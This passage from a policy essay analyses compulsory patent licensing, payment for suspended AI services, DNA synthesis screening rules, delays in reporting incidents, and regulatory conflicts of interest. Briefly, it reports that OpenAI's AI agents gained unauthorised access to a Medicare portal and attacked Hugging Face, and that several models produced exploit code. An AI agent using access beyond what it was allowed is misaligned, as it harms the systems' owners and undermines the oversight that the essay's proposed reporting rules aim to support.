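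The appeals court heard the case on 5 November 2026. One judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's work was not "for the government" (Schliep, 2026, *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, and questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the outcome.

If Moderna wins, it will not owe the $1.3 billion, and taxpayers may have to compensate the patent owners instead. Arbutus and Genevant sued the government in March to preserve that claim. In July, the government asked the Court of Federal Claims to dismiss much of the suit, arguing that the court could not hear that part because of the settlement with Moderna, which was still subject to appeal (Davis (2026), in *US Seeks Toss Of Arbutus Patent Suit Over Moderna Vaccine*). Patent owners can therefore spend years finding out whether the company or the government has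 to pay them.

Another company, mNG Bio, has had more success in keeping both routes open. In June, the Court of Federal Claims let it pursue the government while it also sued Moderna elsewhere, according to Akin's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* (2026). Contractors can't always rely on patent licences held by the government either. When Northwestern University sued Moderna, the company cited the university's licence to the federal government but failed to escape the suit, as Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports.

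Companies can also settle patent disputes by agreeing to license patents to each other, which is how GSK and Moderna ended two vaccine cases in November (Clough (2026), in *GSK, Moderna End COVID Vaccine Patent Fight In Delaware*).

Until the appeal ends, the health department could say in its emergency contracts who will pay if a court finds infringement. It could promise to reimburse the manufacturer up to a stated limit. An unlimited promise would need special legal authority, because agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided.

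### European and British rules

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created an EU-wide compulsory licence, an official permission to use a patent without the owner's consent. The regulation came into force in January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. The European Commission can grant a licence only if voluntary agreements or other means cannot secure the product in a reasonable time. The EU must also have declared a crisis under one of the laws listed in the regulation, so a suspected plot alone would not be enough.

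Before granting a licence, the Commission must hear from the patent owner and consult an advisory body of national representatives. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for that body's opinion, though the Commission can make a licence effective immediately in urgent cases. The licence names the manufacturer, limits how much it can make, forbids most exports and expires when the crisis ends.

The manufacturer pays the owner an amount that the Commission sets. The Commission considers the economic value of the licence and any public money that helped develop the invention. It can also consider how much of the research cost the owner has already recovered.

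A European licence does not require the owner to disclose trade secrets. The regulation requires both sides not to undermine the licensing process, and ECTA (2026), a European association of trade mark specialists, asks whether a manufacturer could use that duty to demand know-how. That looks unlikely, since another article expressly rules out any obligation to disclose. The regulation also leaves the suspension of trial data protection to separate medicines law.

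Britain's system is closer to the American one. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department, or anyone it authorises in writing, can use a patent "for the services of the Crown" without negotiating first. If the department and the owner cannot agree on payment, a court decides.

In 1965, the House of Lords decided a version of the Moderna question in a case brought by Pfizer. It ruled by three votes to two that buying an antibiotic for National Health Service hospital patients was a service of the Crown, even though the patients received the benefit. A British vaccine contractor with written authorisation would therefore have a stronger precedent than Moderna had.

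British law can also compensate a patent owner for profit it lost because the government gave the supply contract to someone else, but only if the owner shows that it could have filled the contract with its existing capacity. That condition makes sense in an emergency, when a government usually turns to a second manufacturer because the first cannot make enough.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
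|---|---|---|---|
| When the power applies | Any use by or for the government | A declared EU crisis, as a last resort | Services of the Crown, with wider uses in a declared emergency |
| Who can use the patent | Agencies and authorised contractors | A manufacturer named in the licence | Departments and anyone they authorise in writing |
| Who pays | The government, if section 1498 applies | The manufacturer | The government department |
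| Who sets the payment | The Court of Federal Claims, if the parties do not settle | The European Commission | A court, if the parties do not agree |
| Trade secrets | Outside the power | No duty to disclose | No general duty to disclose |

On paper, the American and British systems are clearly faster. The European procedure gives the owner more chance to object and may lead to a voluntary deal, but several rounds of consultation could take up the first weeks of an outbreak.

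### Does overriding patents discourage invention?

The main objection to overriding patents is that companies will invest less if they expect governments to pay little for successful products. This risk is greatest for products with no ordinary market. Bayer sold Cipro for many common infections, but a company that develops a treatment for an engineered virus might have a government as its only customer. Once the company has paid for development, the government can offer a low price and threaten to override the patent.

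Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends $300 million on a treatment that has a 10% chance of ever being needed. To break even on average, it must expect this much profit if an emergency comes:

$300 million ÷ 0.10 = $3 billion

No one would make that investment for a royalty of $20 million. But if the government had paid $200 million of the development cost, the company would have risked only $100 million, and the break-even profit would fall to $1 billion. A government that has carried two-thirds of the risk has a reasonable claim to a lower price. Advance purchase contracts reduce the company's risk further by promising sales.

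That reply doesn't always apply, because the patent owner may not be the company that received public money. The US government supported Moderna's vaccine generously, but Arbutus and Genevant were claiming payment for earlier work on the delivery technology. A court that cut their royalty because of Moderna's subsidies would penalize them for help given to another company. Under the European rule, the relevant public support is support for the particular invention, which avoids this problem.

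Some historical evidence suggests that overriding patents does not always reduce innovation. After the First World War, the United States licensed German-owned chemical patents to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) found that American invention in the affected fields rose by about 20%. In later work with Jörg Baten and Nicola Bianchi, Moser found that German inventors whose patents had been licensed also patented more afterwards, perhaps because they faced new competition.

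Those firms could sell dyes and other chemicals to many customers, and they had little reason to expect another confiscation soon. But a maker of biodefence drugs depends on one buyer that may use the power again. Governments could reduce the damage to investment by agreeing on a price formula before development starts, including what they will pay if they bring in a second manufacturer.

### Paying for disclosed secrets

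US law can treat a trade secret as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data that the company had submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. The government did not owe compensation if Monsanto had known when it submitted the data that regulators might disclose it. Before a health agency receives a company's manufacturing records, it should therefore state what it may share.

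Valuing a secret is harder than valuing a patent licence because publication destroys the secret. Suppose a secret process earns its owner an extra $100 million a year and would probably stay secret for another five years. Publishing it could cost the owner up to $500 million, before adjusting for the delay in earning that money. Sharing it confidentially with one emergency factory might do far less harm and justify a much smaller fee.

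The government's original purchase contract could require the company to deposit its instructions and cell lines with a neutral organisation, which would release them only if the company could not meet an agreed delivery target. The contract should also include payment for the company's engineers to train workers at a second factory, since documents can't replace experienced staff.

A similar arrangement could work for model weights, with the government paying a fee to run a copy on its secure computers. If the copy leaked, compensation would cover only the developer's commercial loss and would not stop other people from using the model.

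### Paying for a suspended AI service

A developer that had to suspend a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, would probably have a weaker claim to compensation than one whose model the government took for its own use. Two Supreme Court cases about mines show the difference. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine during the Second World War to prevent a strike. The Court required it to compensate the owner for losses it caused. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more urgent work. The Court decided the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

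Both cases concerned wartime measures, and no court has applied them to an AI model. But a temporary suspension looks more like the closed gold mines, while forcing a developer to hand over a copy of its weights looks more like the seized coal mine. A developer that proves a suspension was unlawful might get its service restored but receive no money, because US law makes it difficult to win damages for officials' policy decisions. In the EU, a company can claim damages from the Commission for an unlawful decision, but normally only if the breach was sufficiently serious.

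If lawmakers chose to compensate developers, lost revenue would be the wrong measure, because a suspended service also costs less to run. A service that earns $10 million a day and saves $4 million a day in computing costs while offline would lose $120 million over 20 days:

20 × ($10 million − $4 million) = $120 million

That figure leaves out revenue lost when customers never return, and losses at businesses that had built products on the model. Compensating for all these losses could make officials hesitate to suspend a dangerous model. It would also reward a developer for releasing a product it should have tested better.

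A narrower rule would pay nothing if independent experts confirmed the dangerous capability. It would cover documented losses if the experts found that officials had lacked reasonable evidence, or had kept the order in force after a repair passed the agreed tests. Officials would have a financial reason to check the evidence quickly, and a developer that reported a possible danger would have some protection if it turned out to be a false alarm.

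## Where commercial interests conflict with public security

Governments can compensate companies for obeying emergency orders, but companies make many of the decisions that affect public security before any order exists. They choose how carefully to check customers, when to admit a mistake and whether to release a product that a rival is about to match. They also help write the rules for those decisions.

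### The cost of screening DNA orders

Screening mostly benefits the public, but the DNA supplier has to pay for software and staff, delay some customers and refuse others. Gammack argues from his experience at Ansa that a rival that skips screening avoids these burdens and may win the order. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) adds that misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker without good order records, so a careless supplier might never face the consequences.

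Free software can check sequences cheaply, but checking customers takes more work. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Take a new customer who places a single $100 order, on which the supplier would earn $15 before any check (the order and the profit are invented). The two methods would leave it with:

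Human reviewer: $15 − $14.04 = $0.96

AI-assisted check: $15 − $1.18 = $13.82

A rival that checks nobody keeps the full $15, so automating the checks would remove most of its advantage on a routine order. Automation would help less with an ambiguous order, which still needs an expert to review it and may arrive late.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Both could be right, since large companies handle much of the trade and some small ones may screen without saying so.

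It is less clear how much business careful suppliers lose, because the evidence is mostly testimony from companies that would benefit if their rivals had to screen. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough, a problem that clear rules could fix more easily than lost business.

#### The June 2026 letter

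On 3 June 2026, a group that included leaders of AI and DNA companies published an open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Meta's chief AI officer, and the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa. They concede that the evidence on current threats is mixed, but argue that AI is improving so quickly that Congress should act this session. US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the open letter three weeks later in a letter to the White House science office.

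The AI leaders who signed the letter supported a screening duty that would fall mostly on other companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, presents this as an advantage because screening would place little burden on AI developers. The letter includes no new duty for AI developers, such as reporting a user who seeks help with a weapon. That doesn't make its argument wrong, since many academic scientists and former security officials also signed, and screening would work even against a plotter who used a downloaded model. But the AI companies' signatures are weak evidence that they would accept burdensome rules for themselves.

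The DNA companies that signed have a different interest. Twist and Ansa already screen, so their costs might rise only slightly while some competitors would have to catch up. Another signatory founded Aclid, which sells screening software. Suppliers would probably pass part of the cost on to laboratories, and taxpayers would pay for government testing. AI developers could cover some of the cost by paying for customer-checking tools that small suppliers could use for free, preferably through a fund the developers did not control.

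#### A bill, a state law and a federal policy

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would cover almost the whole American market, but it is still a bill. California has already enacted a narrower measure, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The White House issued a policy for federally funded research on 5 November, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

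| | Senate bill | California law | Federal grant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States | Suppliers and machine makers that produce in California or sell to customers there | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers |
| Order records | No explicit duty to keep them | Required through a 2024 federal framework | At least eight years |
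| Proof of compliance | Audits and random test orders | The company's own public statement | Government testing of screening tools and suppliers |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| Status | In committee | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Full force in October 2027 |

The federal policy has the most demanding checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use. Suppliers must also report flagged orders, which partly fills the gap in federal reporting duties.

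But a supplier with only private customers can ignore all of this. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens is done without federal money. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

The Senate bill would reach those private customers. It would also create a system for suppliers to report worrying orders without exposing customers' details, which could reveal when someone has split a design between several companies. The bill doesn't mention record-keeping, which is odd because the letter's signatories wanted it to be compulsory. The Commerce Department might require records when it writes the regulations, since auditors would need them to inspect. The bill's definition would also exclude an American supplier that sells only abroad, and NTI wants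 Congress to cover sales to foreign customers as well.

California's law is broader than the federal policy in that it applies regardless of who funds the customer. It turns the 2024 framework's recommendations for suppliers into legal duties, including those worded as "should." *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a 2024 forum post, lists reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping order records among them.

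However, the law adopts a fixed version of that framework, so later federal versions will not change the state standard unless the legislature agrees. The framework was due to lower the minimum length for screening from 200 to 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) in October 2026, but California has delayed that step by a year. A supplier may therefore have to meet an old state standard and a new federal one at the same time.

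California's public statements of compliance could also help attackers by showing them which suppliers to avoid. IFP argues that screening deters attackers partly because they cannot tell which suppliers do it. But customers need a way to find a compliant supplier. Regulators could let verified buyers check a supplier's status privately, though an official list of certified suppliers would be hard to keep secret once thousands of laboratories used it.

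The penalties may not deter a large company. At $5,000 a day, a violation in California would have to last 150 days to reach the $750,000 maximum in the Senate bill. The European Union's proposed biotechnology law would allow fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, according to Hopkins. For a supplier with $400 million in revenue, that would be up to $20 million. Losing certification could hurt the supplier even more if most of its customers had federal grants.

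Rules can also protect the companies that asked for them from competition. Hopkins warns that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than new ones. Hovde and colleagues, who support a mandate, reply that free tools exist and that small firms mostly compete on difficult, specialised DNA. They suggest letting start-ups that already work closely with each customer document their checks more simply. This seems fair if those start-ups still face the same test orders as other suppliers, because an attacker could also use a small supplier.

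The overall cost looks modest next to the possible benefit. A British analysis cited by IFP found £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening, and a net gain of £150 million a year. Together these figures imply annual costs of about £60 million:

£150 million ÷ (3.50 − 1) = £60 million

The benefits could fall to less than a third of the estimate and still exceed the costs. They depend on how often attacks would happen and how many screening would stop, which nobody can measure well. IFP's own model suggests that screening achieves little when only a few suppliers do it, but becomes more effective quickly once more than 50% to 60% take part. This is a good argument for a mandate, but the model relies on assumptions about how attackers behave.

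Technology could later weaken the case for DNA screening. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security, welcome the federal policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. But they warn that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, citing new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces and more capable AI agents. A law should therefore let regulators update the technical standard, as the Senate bill does at least every two years.

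Congress has little time left to pass anything this year. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants the House bill's sponsors and their Senate counterparts to agree on a single text and pass it early in the next Congress.

### Telling the government about a mistake

A company that tells the government about its own failure may lose customers or face an investigation. An OpenAI incident unrelated to biology shows how long disclosure can take. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The company discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September.

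Those dates leave a range for each delay:

| Stage | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
| Discovery to telling the government | 10 days | 40 days |
| Access to telling the government | 72 days | 101 days |

The time before discovery reflects weak monitoring, and no reporting deadline could have shortened it. Commercial pressure matters more after discovery, when someone at the company has to decide what to do about the problem. The dates alone do not show why OpenAI needed at least ten days.

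A company can have good reasons to wait a little before reporting. Its engineers may need to confirm that the access really happened, check whether other systems were involved and stop it from happening again. A mistaken report could send officials looking in the wrong place. OpenAI was also dealing that summer with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These reasons could justify a brief first report that leaves many questions unanswered, but they are much less convincing reasons to send nothing for weeks.

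In a biological case, even the shortest total delay would be dangerous. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 56 days to complete their tasks. Someone who got dangerous help from a model and started work at once would have had more time than that before the government heard anything. During an outbreak, the reporting stage alone could do great harm. If cases doubled every five days, they would increase fourfold in ten days and 256-fold in 40.

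The Medicare incident probably did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the state's 15-day limit would not have applied. OpenAI would have met that limit only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August.

A better rule would give the company a day or two to send a provisional notice once an employee has good reason to suspect that someone has gained unauthorised access to a government system or received dangerous biological help. The government could not treat the notice as an admission of fault. Someone outside the product and sales teams, with direct access to the board, should decide whether to send it.

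Employees also need protection if their managers ignore a warning. California's SB 53 already forbids large AI developers from punishing staff who report certain catastrophic dangers, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. After each serious incident, companies could publish when it happened, when they discovered it and when they first reported it. Outsiders could then see whether a company was slow to detect the problem or to disclose it.

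### Slowing down while rivals continue

Competition can make a company abandon a safety promise even when it still believes in the reason for the promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one under which it would not pause over inadequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

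Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped development while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous.

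Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read an early draft and told Time that he found the change understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point that forced the company to act. A simpler objection is that the new policy lets Anthropic continue when pausing would be expensive, which is when a promise to pause is most useful. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

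The old policy had at least some effect on biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. But adding safeguards costs much less than pausing development, so the episode does not show that Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

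The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on what would-be attackers would do if it held a model back. Imagine 100 people who would try to misuse a new model, and safeguards that would stop 90 of them. Ten would succeed. A rival offers an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. If all 100 went to the rival, 50 would succeed, so holding back the safer model would make things worse. But if only ten switched and the others gave up, five would succeed, and the pause would have halved the harm. The break-even point is 20 people:

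20 × 0.5 = 10

These numbers are invented, but they show why a significant lead matters. If no rival has an equivalent model, attackers cannot switch to one, and a pause is more effective. The calculation leaves out that one company's release can push rivals to hurry their own, and Anthropic's argument gives them the same excuse to continue.

Voluntary promises cannot solve this problem for long, because each company can justify breaking its promise by citing a rival that broke one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers and officials would learn of the change, but rivals would still have the same reason to weaken their own frameworks.

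A common rule could set a minimum level of protection for any model that crosses a defined threshold of biological capability. Independent testers would decide whether a model had crossed it, and every developer selling in the United States would have to meet the requirement before release. Anthropic could then hold back a model without losing American customers to a less careful American rival. It could still lose ground to developers abroad, and the rule would do little about models that people had already downloaded. Even with those gaps, the rule would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being cautious.

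### Companies and the officials who regulate them

Governments need the expertise of AI and DNA synthesis companies to write good rules for those technologies. James Diggans, Twist's head of policy and biosecurity, also chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening body. AI and synthesis companies may also supply the government and pay for public research. AI developers, for example, are providing much of the support for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Officials may hesitate to challenge a company whose staff or models they depend on.

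Purchases of medical countermeasures have raised similar concerns. In 2020, the Washington Post reported that the head of the US health department's preparedness office had earlier been a paid consultant to Emergent BioSolutions. His office had since agreed a ten-year contract with the company for smallpox vaccine. His consulting work does not prove that the contract was improper. Because few companies can make such a vaccine, officials may have worked for a supplier they later buy from, which can make a reasonable purchase look like a favour.

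Governments have interests of their own too. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. An agency that earns money from an export has a reason to allow it, regardless of the security risk. Officials can also punish a particular company. A judge found that they had done this to Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The order to withdraw Fable 5 covered only Anthropic's models, although several models from other companies produced the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests.

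The new DNA policy creates another opportunity for selective treatment. NIST will decide which screening tools pass, and a supplier without an approved tool will lose its federally funded customers. These decisions could determine whether a small business succeeds or fails. NIST should publish its criteria, give reasons when it rejects a tool and offer a quick appeal. It should keep the test sequences secret, because they could help both attackers and companies that want to cheat on the test.

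#### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

Independent evaluators are more useful when the company they evaluate does not choose or pay them. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

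AI developers now hire the specialists who test their models for biological risks. Instead, all large developers could contribute to a central fund that pays these specialists, and CAISI could assign them. The analogy with Gujarat has limits because chimney smoke is easier to measure than a model's usefulness to a future attacker. Qualified biosecurity testers are also scarce, and some would have previously worked for the company they were assigned to test, so the fund might need to train more first.

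Disclosing interests is simpler, but it can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The experiment used small sums and strangers, so the effect on experienced officials could differ.

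Disclosure should therefore come with limits on what a person with a conflict can do. The June letter lists its signatories' affiliations, so readers can see that Aclid's founder might profit from a mandate. An official deciding which sequences suppliers must check for would also need to know about investments, consulting fees and research grants. Someone with a large stake could still explain the science to the committee, but should leave before it votes.

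Separating purchasing from regulation deals with pressure inside the government. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The Commerce Department could face a similar conflict. It would write the screening rules under the Senate bill, while Hopkins proposes tax incentives and export finance to help American screening companies grow. Different offices should handle regulation and promotion, and the people who certify a tool should not have targets for selling it abroad.

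Completely separating vaccine buyers from regulators could slow an emergency response. Buyers need to know what regulators will accept, and regulators need to know which products are urgent. They can share that information as long as buyers cannot approve a product or penalise a regulator who rejects it. A written record of their contacts would make improper pressure easier to detect later.

Common rules also protect companies from officials. If the government restricts one model because of a dangerous capability, it should test the closest rivals for the same capability within a few days and treat them alike unless it can explain the difference. Officials should be able to act on an immediate danger before those tests are done. A company that reports a flaw in another company's model should have to disclose whether it competes with or invests in that company. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic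 and develops its own models, would have had to disclose both interests when it warned officials about Fable 5. Its warning may still have been sincere, and officials should want such warnings.

#### The White House accord

The administration's main agreement with AI companies includes some of these ideas but is not legally binding. President Trump signed the voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

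An outside auditor could find problems that a company's managers would prefer to ignore, and report them to a board committee. But nobody can go to court to enforce the accord. A company could reduce its commitments when they became expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If each company chooses its own auditor, the accord would also repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

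The accord covers only six companies, none of which is a DNA supplier. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. A private understanding between the president and a few large companies could also make selective treatment worse, because a company that falls out with the White House has no legal standard to rely on. Congress could keep the accord's useful parts by requiring independent audits of every developer whose models reach a set capability level and letting an agency outside the White House assign the auditors.
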